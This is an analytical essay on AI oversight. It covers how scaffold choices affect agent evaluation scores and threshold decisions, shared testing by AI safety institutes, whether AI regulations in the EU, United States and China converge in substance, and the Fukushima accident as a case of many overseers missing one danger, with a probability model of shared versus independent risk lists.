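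Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, and among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. However, they chose striking examples to argue for a position, and one would expect a specialized scaffold to beat a general one. Small changes to the scaffold can also make almost no difference. In a joint exercise reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several institutes tested two open models on hacking tasks. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. When an agent lost its tool for running Python programs, it ran them from the command line instead. But evaluators do not know beforehand whether a new model will be sensitive to the scaffold.

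In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used more than 30,000 runs from 22 tests to measure how far rankings depend on choices such as the scaffold, the software around a model. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the test. Even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from having tried so few scaffolds.

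Their formula explains why. Once there are very many tasks, it reduces to:

reliability = M ÷ (M + S/n)

M is the variance in scores due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If M and S are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. If five evaluators all use the same scaffold, n is still 1, however many tasks they run. The estimates are rough, since most of the tests had data for only two or three scaffolds.

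### Five evaluators below the threshold

Thresholds matter more to overseers than rankings do, and a shared scaffold can mislead them about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when it ranks every model correctly. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model would solve 65 percent with a good scaffold, but the scaffold that everyone uses cuts off long answers, which lowers the score to 55 percent.

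In a hypothetical case, a developer, two government institutes, a non-profit and an auditor test the same model with the same scaffold. Their results differ by chance, at 53, 54, 55, 56 and 57 percent. All five place the model below the threshold, and their close agreement makes the result look reliable. A sixth evaluator using the same scaffold would probably also get about 55 percent. If the scaffold lowered every model's score by 10 points, the models would still be ranked perfectly, and nobody would see a reason to look further.

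Now suppose that the five use different scaffolds, which lower the model's score by 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 points. Ignoring random variation, they report 55, 57, 59, 62 and 64 percent. Two results are above the threshold, and the disagreement gives the evaluators a reason to compare their methods. An overseer who averaged the reports would get 59.4 percent and still wrongly place the model below the threshold. The highest score is the better guide, because a poor scaffold can easily hide an ability but seldom creates one.

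Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results from one scaffold because of data leakage, in which a test exposes material that the model should not have. They found the leak only by analyzing the logs, after they had paid for the runs. Someone should therefore read the logs behind the highest score before anyone acts on it.

The developer could also leave a margin by strengthening its safeguards at a score of 50 percent instead of 60. That would work in this example, but not if the scaffold lowered the model's score by 34 points, as the general-purpose one did with GPT-5.

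### When institutes ran the same test separately

In a trial by the institutes' international network in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a set of school math problems. The Americans measured 96.4 percent, the British 94.8 and the Singaporeans 89.9 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The three teams then exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent.

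This is the best evidence for keeping some software separate. If all three had used Singapore's original setup, they would presumably have agreed on about 90 percent, and nobody would have looked for an error.

For a second test, on reading comprehension, the American, British and Singaporean institutes deliberately wrote different instructions. The American institute spent longer refining its instructions and got a score of 82.7, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. None of the scores was a mistake, but only the American one would have met a threshold of 80.

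The network concluded that members should agree on methods first. For its second exercise, in February 2025, it fixed the instructions for the hacking tests in advance and used Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time and made the review of the results more robust. However, Britain ran all the hacking tests, so there was no second set of scores to compare with its own. In another part of the exercise, native speakers checked an automated grader's marks in ten languages and found discrepancies in several, especially languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

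In the third exercise, later in 2025, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the same set-up on two groups of hacking tasks and then varied the settings. For one group, Cybench, they used CAISI's version, which was based on the copy in Inspect Evals, so the code behind four governments' tests came from the same source.

The other group of tasks contained faults. A keyword search found signs of missing files, failed connections and similar problems in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. One task's instructions gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues warn that such problems may have made the models look less capable than they were, although a better model would probably have found a way around them. The testers found the wrong file name by reading the transcripts.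 Comparing scores between institutes would not have exposed it, because the error was in the task itself.

The exercises also gave some members much more control than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in all three. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform, Moonshot. The AI models that graded the answers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Swahili but had no control over the grading software. The published reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work, and they do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger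 role.

### What sharing is worth

Kenya's part in the exercise also supports sharing. It contributed ten tasks to a test covering nine languages without needing to run a model. Shared software offers small institutes a similar benefit, because they can begin with the library's 200 tests instead of writing their own. Kapoor and colleagues say that setting up one agent test could take a person a week before they built a common harness, and now takes hours.

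Common software also lets evaluators compare models. Kapoor and colleagues found that before the leaderboard, only two of its nine tests had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models they studied. Published scores for the other seven tests reflected differences between scaffolds as well as between models, so a regulator could not have used them to judge which model was more dangerous.

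A large group of users should find more errors than one team working alone, but somebody needs time to correct them. In September 2025 eight staff members of the British and American institutes told Arcadia Impact about their problems with Inspect Evals, software that governments use to check frontier models. These included tests that crashed, badly configured tools and failures that nobody had noticed at the time. Arcadia had asked for funding for three full-time staff but received only enough for 1.2. It asked donors for another $50,000, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, gave $10,000 from a grant budget he controls.

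Arcadia complained that users who distrust the library run their own quality checks, which duplicates effort. It does, but the checks also catch mistakes that the library's maintainers missed. If everyone trusted the maintainers enough to stop checking, the remaining mistakes would be harder to find.

Evaluators could sensibly share tasks, scorers and logs while each builds its own scaffold. This would follow NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's July guidance, which recommends grading all models in the same way even when evaluators adapt the instructions to each one. That division would have helped in the example of the five evaluators. It would not have caught every problem in 2024, because some came from how the software read the answers, so at least one evaluator should also write its own scorer.

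The extra runs need not be expensive. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. Engineers' time costs more, and the institutes that can least afford it gain the most from using somebody else's scaffold.

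## Do oversight regimes converge in substance or only in vocabulary?

Shared test software can help evaluators agree on what a model can do, but their governments may still require different things of its developer. Two oversight regimes can match at one of four levels without matching at the others: the words officials use, what the law requires, how officials enforce it and what companies do. California and New York use similar wording to require frontier developers to report safety incidents, but California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. If only one state checked the reports, enforcement would differ too. A company that works in both states might still report every incident within 72 hours, because one routine is simpler than two.

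### Similar words

Researchers often start by comparing the text, because software can process thousands of pages quickly. A text-similarity program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with related meanings get similar lists. It then averages the lists for each document and scores how closely two averages match, with 1 for a perfect match.

*Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) compares the AI Act with encyclopedia entries on three theories of ethics, using eight programs that score how similar texts are in meaning. For the Act's preamble and the entry on duty-based ethics, SBERT gave a score of 0.440 and GTE-base gave 0.949. Neither score means much alone, but all eight programs placed the Act closer to duty-based ethics than to the other two theories, so rankings within one program are more trustworthy than raw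 scores.

A score also needs a baseline, because documents of the same kind resemble each other whatever their content. The three entries describe rival theories, but their SBERT similarity scores were at least 0.765 for every pair, and no entry scored above 0.440 against the Act. Legal documents probably resemble each other in the same way. A score of 0.8 between the AI Act and a Brazilian AI bill would be striking if the Act scored only 0.5 against an EU law on toys, but not if it also scored 0.8 there.

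Even with a baseline, a program would probably rate "report within 15 days" and "report within 72 hours" as nearly identical. Preambles may also exaggerate agreement. Every program rated the Act's preamble as closer to all three entries than the Act's binding provisions were, presumably because preambles state general aims. Albayrakoglu and Aydin add that two texts can match because one borrowed from the other, because both drew on a common tradition, or because their drafters faced the same problem. Similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, as anyone studying isomorphism would want to do.

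### The company that "safety" keeps

Guo and Zhang examined which terms appear near one another in official texts from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Their co-occurrence score runs from -1 to 1, and a positive score means that two terms share a window more often than expected by chance.

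Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that tend to appear together, and measured each term's importance in two ways. Degree centrality is the share of the other terms that a term is linked to. In the EU network, "high risk" scores 0.367, meaning it is linked to 18 of the 49 other terms. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with influential terms, so it tends to pick out a tight cluster. Guo and Zhang interpret that cluster as the machinery through which a government acts.

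| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Most influential cluster | Conformity assessment, notified bodies, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labels |
| Closest neighbor of "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Windows with that neighbor that also contain "safety" | 715 of 975 | 14 of 15 | 128 of 135 |

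Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system that should perform reliably, and China as a service whose output should not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang doubt that technical adjustments could ever align the three approaches.

The American part of the safety comparison is weak because the link between safety and robustness depends on a single mention of "robustness" in all the American texts. Each mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appears in only 15. "Reliability", the next closest neighbor, also occurs once. The European link is much better supported, although the AI Act's repetition of the stock phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights" must account for some of it. The Chinese comparison has a translation problem, because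 *anquan* means both safety and security. Merging the two words in the English texts might make the networks look more alike.

The contrast between procedures is more convincing. Terms such as "conformity assessment" in the EU texts and "content" and "label" in the Chinese texts occur dozens of times each, and they correspond to things officials do. But Guo and Zhang studied only the texts of three jurisdictions, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. The American texts include President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

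### Shared commitments

Hand-coding, in which researchers read documents and mark which ideas from a list each one contains, can capture meaning better than counting words. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) hand-coded 74 national and three regional strategies. Of the national strategies, 71 include support for research and 68 include ethical use of AI, but only 23 include human rights as a goal. Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation or concentrate on legislation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence" and warn that ethical language without specific commitments could erode public trust.

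A yes-or-no mark counts one sentence about ethics as much as a funded regulator. The figures are also better evidence of agreement than of convergence, which means growing more alike over time. Faveri and Bhasin plotted the number of strategies that contained each idea in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only three from 2017, so the lines partly reflect when governments published. Percentages would not have helped much with so few documents in some years. Faveri and Bhasin also left out 11 strategies that were not in English, which may have removed some of the more unusual ones.

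Faveri and Bhasin found that national AI strategies in Africa closely matched the African Union's, and they think governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. This would be mimetic isomorphism, though copying a good template also makes sense for a government with a small staff. The Nordic and Baltic countries also share a regional strategy, but they agree mainly on broad ethics and differ on goals and methods.

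At first sight, international bodies agree less. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, collected 13 documents from bodies including the EU, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, and hand-coded six of them. They identified 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six.

All six documents share 18 of the 75 concepts. They could have shared at most 30, because the Council of Europe's convention contains only that many. If the concepts had been scattered at random among documents of these sizes, only about three would have appeared in all six, so the agreement is considerable by that baseline. However, the documents are not six independent opinions, because the G20 statement was based on the OECD's recommendation. One legal researcher did the coding, and another might have drawn up a different list.

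Golpayegani and colleagues found that shared terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stand for different values. Even within the EU, the early ethics guidelines stressed accountability, while later documents, including the AI Act, replaced much of that language with the language of compliance and enforcement.

### Matching requirements

To compare legal duties, a researcher has to decide when two of them count as the same. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, mapped federal and provincial AI requirements in Canada to common functions. His company's framework builds on a framework from the American agency NIST that divides AI risk management into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. For a high-impact system, he lists peer review under the federal rules, an accountability framework in Ontario, an enhanced privacy assessment in Quebec and enhanced accuracy checks in Alberta.

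The framework lets a company plan all four in one document, as intended, and Etemad himself calls the Canadian rules fragmented. The mapping is not evidence that the jurisdictions agree. An expert who reviews a visa system does different work from a lawyer who assesses a hiring tool's use of personal data. The broader the category, the more agreement a researcher will find, and a single category called "reduce risk" would fit every Canadian requirement.

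Drug regulation offers a method for finding differences. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) is a set of 101 pairs of passages from American and European medicines guidance, built to test whether AI models can detect contradictions. The American regulator recommends following gene therapy patients for 15 years, while its European counterpart decides the period case by case. Overlooking such a difference can delay a company by a year or more if it has to repeat a study. The same method should catch differences between AI laws, such as 15 days versus 72 hours.

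*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI duties. It covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, so it leaves out the United States and China. Five researchers, with help from AI tools, examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals, looking for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision they recorded who must act, when, and with what legal force. They also recorded when a thorough search found nothing, to distinguish gaps in the law from gaps in the research. Outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

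Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Japan and Kenya covered every area without any binding law. Only the EU and South Korea legally required general-purpose AI providers across the economy to assess such risks, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

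The study drew its four areas partly from the AI Act, so the EU was likely to come out as the most complete. It discloses this bias, which would affect most studies of this kind. A regime that handled the same dangers in another way, such as through liability for harm, could look emptier than it is. The number of provisions also depends on how a legislature divides its text, because the study normally counted each section once.

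### Enforcement

Two regimes that impose identical duties could treat companies quite differently. A researcher could compare them by collecting records of inspections, information requests, orders, fines and court cases, and noting what prompted each. The AI laws are too new to have long enforcement records, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules.

Longer enforcement records could still mislead. Suppose two regulators each fine nobody for a year, but one has inspected fifty companies and persuaded ten to fix a problem, while the other has no inspectors. Judged by fines alone, the two would appear to have converged completely. Equally strict regimes could also appear to diverge because they act at different times. Nannini and colleagues describe EU regulation as checking products before sale and American regulation as acting against harmful conduct afterwards. If the European check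 worked well, it would keep unsafe products off the market and leave few penalties to count, while an equally strict American regime might produce many lawsuits.

Formal powers are easier to compare than the capacity to use them. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies with a role in governing general-purpose AI had mandates older than the technology, and that almost none of the evaluation bodies had power to act on their findings. They did not measure staff, budgets or skills, so a body with strong powers but very few staff might look like a serious enforcer in their data.

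### What companies do

Policy documents cannot show whether companies work alike, because a company may not follow its own policies. Researchers can instead interview staff, inspect records or watch people work. For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed one person at each of nine British financial firms between June and August 2023. Eight of the firms used AI, and all eight tested their models and had people overseeing the output.

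All the firms had human oversight but organized it differently, so a survey that checked only whether they had it would have shown complete convergence. Four of them, which McGee calls Maintainers, used AI to improve existing investment models or automate office work, and kept their existing controls. At one, a person could override a trade whether a human or a machine had proposed it. Four Adaptors used AI for new purposes, such as summarizing client calls, and changed their controls more. All four reorganized human oversight and made plans for system failure, and some audited more often or put AI developers and risk specialists on the same team.

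McGee attributes the shared core partly to regulation and imitation, and the differences to what each firm used AI for. On this evidence, different practices under the same label are not necessarily a sign of empty compliance, because firms with different risks need different controls.

The interviews rely on descriptions from nine people, none of whom worked on a risk team. Several admitted that a convincing but wrong answer can fool a reviewer. An auditor could compare practices more directly by planting errors in an AI system's output and counting how many each firm's reviewers catch.

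For frontier models, practice may converge even where the laws do not. Schwab and colleagues set out a disagreement about whether EU rules will change what companies do elsewhere. Christoph argues that a company can sell one model everywhere and give full documentation only to its European customers at little extra cost. Iradukunda argues that companies that sign the GPAI Code will use its safety measures everywhere, because the measures apply to the model itself and adapting a model to each market is expensive.

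Oversight regimes could differ on paper while models behave much the same across countries, because developers can vary their paperwork more easily than their training. A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents will normally refuse in Kenya as well as in France, although Kenya has no binding law on such models. The uniformity would then come from a few developers and last only as long as they chose to keep it.

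### A test for substance

A stricter way to compare two regimes is to ask whether evidence that satisfied one overseer would satisfy the other. Convergence in substance also requires that a developer that fell short would face similar consequences under both regimes, and that developers do the work they describe. Finally, the regimes must have become more alike over time, because two regimes that always agreed have not converged.

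The EU and California both cover the risk that a new model could give someone with basic training serious help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI wrote one framework to satisfy both the EU's GPAI Code and California's law, so much of the same evidence would probably be accepted in both places. However, the Code requires measurable risk tiers, while California holds a developer to its own published framework, whose thresholds might be too vague for the Code. The EU's compute threshold is also lower, so some models fall under its rules but not California's. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found no direct counterpart in the AI Act to California's "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident".

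Requirements have converged in substance, but only partially and only for the largest developers. Convergence in practice is harder to judge, because outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI's staff consult the legal framework or the company's own before a release.

The EU and China both use words such as "safety" and "risk", but a biological-weapons assessment written for EU regulators would not cover everything a Chinese official expects. The Chinese texts that Guo and Zhang studied put much more weight on registering services, grading risks and labeling generated content. There is also little public evidence that company practices are similar. Several leading Chinese developers had published no frontier safety framework by December 2025, though they may test for the same dangers privately.

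Labeling is a better candidate for convergence between the EU and China, because the AI Act, like China's rules, requires labels on some AI-generated content. A researcher could buy the same kind of image generator in both markets, create a hundred pictures with each, and count how many still have a label after being copied.

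## Can many overseers all miss the same danger?

Where overseers do converge in substance, adding more of them does not protect against a danger they all leave out. By March 2011, for example, Japan's nuclear regulator, a commission that double-checked its work and a team of foreign experts had all reviewed nuclear safety in Japan. None of them had made the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi power plant prepare for a tsunami as large as the one that wrecked the plant that month.

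### From 3 meters to 15

The plant's designers worked in the 1960s, when engineers commonly estimated natural hazards from historical records. They planned for a tsunami of at most 3.1 meters, the height observed at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. Japan had no records of tsunamis at the site or earthquakes just offshore, and the designers took this as support for the low figure. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that engineers elsewhere usually allowed for the shortness of such records by assuming an earthquake stronger than any on record, as close to the plant as possible. The Japanese designers left out this margin when they assessed earthquakes for the first two reactors.

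In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied it voluntarily and raised its estimate for the Fukushima Daiichi plant to 5.7 meters. In 2009, using newer data on the seabed and tides, it increased the estimate to 6.1 meters and raised the motors of some cooling pumps. But everyone who used the method assumed that no earthquake would cause a tsunami along the part of the Japan Trench, where two plates of the Earth's crust meet, that lies opposite the plant. Repeating the calculation with better data therefore did not test the assumption that mattered most.

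In 2002 a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had proposed a different model, under which such an earthquake was possible. When TEPCO used that model in calculations between 2007 and 2009, the water reached about 15 meters, enough to flood the main buildings. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a Carnegie Endowment study, dates the key simulations to 2008 and says the simulations assumed a repeat of an earthquake in the year 869. The two accounts may describe different runs, but they agree on the height. TEPCO doubted the result. It and other utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the models, so the body that had written the standard method would also judge the challenge to it. The review was unfinished in March 2011, and TEPCO had taken no interim measures.

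The earthquake on 11 March had a magnitude of 9.0. Later modeling put the wave at 13.1 meters just before it reached land, and the water rose to 14 or 15 meters above sea level over much of the site. TEPCO had built the seawater pumps at 4 meters and the main buildings at 10. The flood disabled the pumps, 11 of the 12 emergency diesel generators in service, and the backup batteries of two reactors. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

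### What each reviewer examined

| Body | What it examined | What it did about tsunamis at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | Its own plant, mainly with the standard method | Calculated about 15 meters but did not act on it |
| Japan Society of Civil Engineers | The method that the utilities used | Had begun to reconsider its assumptions |
| Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator | Licenses, equipment, operation and aging | Did not review TEPCO's tsunami calculations |
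| Nuclear Safety Commission | Safety guides, and NISA's work on licenses | Mentioned tsunamis in its guides in 2006, in general terms |
| IAEA review team, 2007 | The regulator's powers, staff and procedures | Did not examine them |

NISA had an opportunity to find the problem shortly before the accident, when it reviewed the plant's oldest reactor. The review concentrated on worn equipment, and in February 2011 NISA allowed the reactor to run for ten more years. Acton and Hibbs quote a senior Japanese executive who thought it would have been difficult to detect the plant's weakness against tsunamis this way. Even a competent review of worn equipment could have missed the problem, because the pumps were vulnerable due to their low position rather than their age.

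The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to be a check on NISA. Its basic design guide, last updated in 1990, did not mention tsunamis specifically. When the commission added them to its earthquake guide in 2006, it required protection against any tsunami that utilities could "appropriately" expect, but gave no height or method. No tsunami experts helped draft the passage, although Japan had plenty.

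The foreign team reviewed NISA in June 2007. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes a six-day main mission by ten experts from nine countries, supported by the agency's staff. They started from NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials, watched an inspection, and compared what they found with the IAEA's standards for regulators, which cover such matters as legal authority, staffing, inspection and management. The IAEA had published guidance on flood hazards in 2003, but it was not among the eight documents the team used for this comparison, and the team's report does not discuss tsunamis.

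The mission's purpose explains much of this. The IAEA described the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but as a way for regulators to learn from each other, and it accepted that countries organize their work differently. Nobody had asked the experts to recalculate how large a tsunami could be. On 28 June, members of the team visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO plant. Less than three weeks later, an earthquake shook that plant harder than its designers had planned for.

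The experts did notice some of the practices that would matter in 2011. They noted that Japanese law did not require utilities to consider accidents worse than those a plant was designed for, because officials thought the plants were already safe enough. They also found that events at foreign plants had usually led to no action in Japan, and they recommended that NISA ensure utilities learned from them. Yet they concluded that Japan's rules "cover all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants". In 2015 the IAEA judged that those rules had fallen short of international practice on reassessing hazards and severe accidents.

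Even the weaknesses that the team found did not always lead to changes. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said the 2007 mission had raised a problem with inspections that Japan never acted on, according to the news report *IAEA* (2016).

### Shared assumptions or a captured regulator?

The Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission of ten members to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. The commission held 900 hours of hearings and drew on interviews with more than 1,000 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" (quoted in Mother Jones, *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal*, 2012). Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that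 the commission also described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has gained control over its regulator.

Regulatory capture is a rival explanation to shared assumptions. A captured regulator may know about a danger and decide not to look into it, so a different list of dangers would not help. There is good evidence of capture at NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Industry experts worked at the agency that gave NISA technical support, and those on loan may not have wanted to criticize their employers. In 2002 TEPCO's top managers resigned after it emerged that staff had falsified reports to regulators for over a decade, but Acton and Hibbs found that the relationship between NISA and the industry did not fundamentally change afterwards.

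Capture explains less well why people outside the industry made the same mistake. Japanese seismologists did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes of that size had struck Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. The foreign experts of 2007 had no stake in TEPCO. Japanese utilities faced unlimited liability for accidents, so TEPCO would have had a strong financial reason to protect its generators if it had taken the 15-meter estimate seriously.

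Sources appear to differ on when NISA learned of that estimate. Acton and Hibbs say that TEPCO told the agency on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. But the IAEA lists NISA among the bodies that considered the analysis and wanted further study, which suggests that it knew earlier. If so, its failure to demand even temporary protection looks much more like capture.

The reviewers shared three things that could have misled even an honest regulator. The utilities all used the same method, which included the same assumption about the sea off Fukushima. The calculations for the plant came from TEPCO, and a senior NISA official confirmed to Acton and Hibbs that the regulator had "neither commissioned nor reviewed" studies of how far a tsunami would climb the site. Finally, most reviews either excluded tsunamis from their scope or mentioned them briefly. Earthquakes received a lot of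 attention, and the plant's main safety equipment seems to have survived the shaking well.

Shared assumptions seem to be the better explanation for the low official tsunami estimate, because even an independent regulator using the standard method would have arrived at about 6 meters. Weak or captured regulation seems to better explain the lack of action once somebody had a higher estimate. A captured regulator with a better method might have calculated 15 meters and not acted on it, which is roughly what TEPCO did.

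### The plants that were ready

Other people acted on flood risk with the knowledge available at the time. In 1979 Tohoku Electric Power Company moved the site of its Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, to higher ground before building it, because one of its civil engineers knew the local history of tsunamis. The plant escaped serious damage in 2011. At Tokai-2, south of Fukushima, the owner had built a wall to protect the seawater pumps but had sealed the pipe openings in only one of the two pump pits. Water flooded the unsealed pit and disabled one emergency generator, but the other two kept their cooling.

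Taiwan built its Chinshan plant in the 1970s, with reactors of essentially the same design as two at Fukushima. Its designers planned for a tsunami of 10.73 meters and put the plant at an elevation of 12 meters, with spare gas turbines at 22 meters and water reservoirs at 62. In December 1999, a storm flooded part of France's Blayais plant. The regulator then ordered all 19 of the country's nuclear stations to reassess their flood protection, and the improvements took seven years and cost €110 million. Japanese experts knew about Blayais but did not rigorously reexamine their own plants.

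These cases support two different conclusions. Onagawa and Tokai-2 had the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi, so differences between companies and the knowledge of one local engineer provided protection that the common system did not. But Acton and Hibbs draw mainly the other conclusion, that Japan should have followed international standards more closely. In 1983, decades before the accident, the IAEA's first guide to flooding at coastal plants called for computer modeling of tsunamis. An IAEA mission after the accident found that the agency's basic safety principles covered all the lessons learned, though the agency was judging its own work. On this reading, Japan's national framework was at fault, and a wider common framework would have exposed its gap.

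The wider framework had gaps too. The flood at Fukushima destroyed the plant's connection to the sea, which it needed to get rid of heat. After 2011, European regulators found that their own countries generally did not require a backup way to remove heat. Without that requirement, plants had a backup only if their owners had gone further than the rules, as at Borssele in the Netherlands, which had eight deep wells.

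### The arithmetic of a shared list

A simple model shows how much a shared list can matter. Suppose that a danger has a 0.9 chance of being on an overseer's list, and that an overseer who looks for a danger has a 0.8 chance of finding it. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one for AI.

If three overseers use one shared list, they can all miss the danger in two ways. It may be missing from the list, with probability 0.1. Or it may be on the list and all three may fail to find it, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072. The total is 0.107. For *n* overseers, with *q* as the chance that the danger is listed and *d* as the chance of finding a listed danger:

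chance that all miss it = (1 − q) + q(1 − d)ⁿ

The first term does not contain *n*, so no number of extra overseers can push the result below 0.1.

If the three draw up their lists independently, each one finds the danger with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and misses it with probability 0.28. The chance that all three miss it is 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.022, or in general:

chance that all miss it = (1 − qd)ⁿ

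| Overseers | One shared list | Independent lists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.000003 |

When overseers share a list, adding a second lowers the chance that all of them miss the danger a good deal, adding a third lowers it a little, and adding a fifth lowers it by almost nothing. Having just one overseer draw up its own list brings most of the gain from independence. If two overseers share a list and a third draws up its own, the chance that all three miss the danger is 0.136 × 0.28 = 0.038, about a third of the chance when all three share a list.

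Fully independent lists are unrealistic, because the people who write them read much of the same research. Suppose that a danger has a 0.05 chance of being absent from the literature that everyone reads, and that each overseer separately drops some of what is there, so that any one list includes the danger with probability 0.9. All three overseers then miss it with probability of about 0.05, roughly halfway between 0.001 for fully independent lists and 0.1 for identical ones. Two institutes that draft their lists from the same five papers therefore gain little independence, even if each spends a month on the work.

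The model also assumes that a danger will be dealt with once someone finds it. TEPCO's engineers found that a 15-meter tsunami was possible, but the accepted method gave 6 meters, so their result looked like an outlier and managers had a reason to set it aside. A shared framework can thus weaken the response to a danger even after someone has noticed it.

### The case for a common framework

Overseers with separate lists may be worse at finding dangers than those who share one, though the comparison so far has assumed they are equally good. Overseers with a common list can divide the work of building tests, train each other's staff and correct each other's mistakes. An overseer working alone has to do all of this itself, so a small institute could end up with a dozen weak tests instead of four good ones.

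The shared list is safer if working alone cuts an overseer's chance of finding a listed danger from 0.8 to below about 0.58. Three overseers with a shared list all miss the danger with probability 0.107. Three with separate lists do equally badly if each misses it with probability 0.475, since 0.475³ is also about 0.107. Each then finds the danger with probability 0.525. Because the danger is on a given list only nine times in ten, each overseer must find a listed danger with probability 0.525 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.58, to match the shared list.

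That threshold depends on the other numbers. If lists contain 98 percent of dangers instead of 90, separate lists do worse than a shared one once detection falls below about 0.71. With five overseers and the original lists, they do worse only below about 0.41. So the argument for a common framework is strongest when the list is nearly complete and there are few overseers. At 90 percent, a small drop in skill would not be enough to favor a common framework, but a new institute that had to invent all its own tests might well have a large drop.

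Common frameworks also help outsiders notice who is falling behind. Acton and Hibbs could list specific ways Japan's tsunami assessments lagged because there was an international standard for comparison. Without one, NISA could have described its approach as a reasonable national choice. The IAEA makes a similar argument for its peer reviews, in which experts from many countries can judge each other's work because they start from the same standards. When AI institutes got different scores on the same math test, using a common test allowed them to trace the error.

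Another advantage of common rules is that they hinder forum shopping, in which a company picks the overseer most likely to approve its product. Suppose that a developer knows about the danger, wants to hide it and needs approval from only one of the three overseers. If their lists are independent, the probability that at least one omits the danger is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.271, and the developer can choose that overseer and be sure of passing. If no list omits it, the chosen overseer still has the usual 0.2 chance of missing it. The danger therefore gets through with probability 0.271 + 0.729 × 0.2 = 0.417, compared with 0.28 under a shared list, even though the overseers are equally skilled in both cases. This does not apply if the developer is also unaware of the danger, or if every overseer can examine the model whether or not the developer chooses it.

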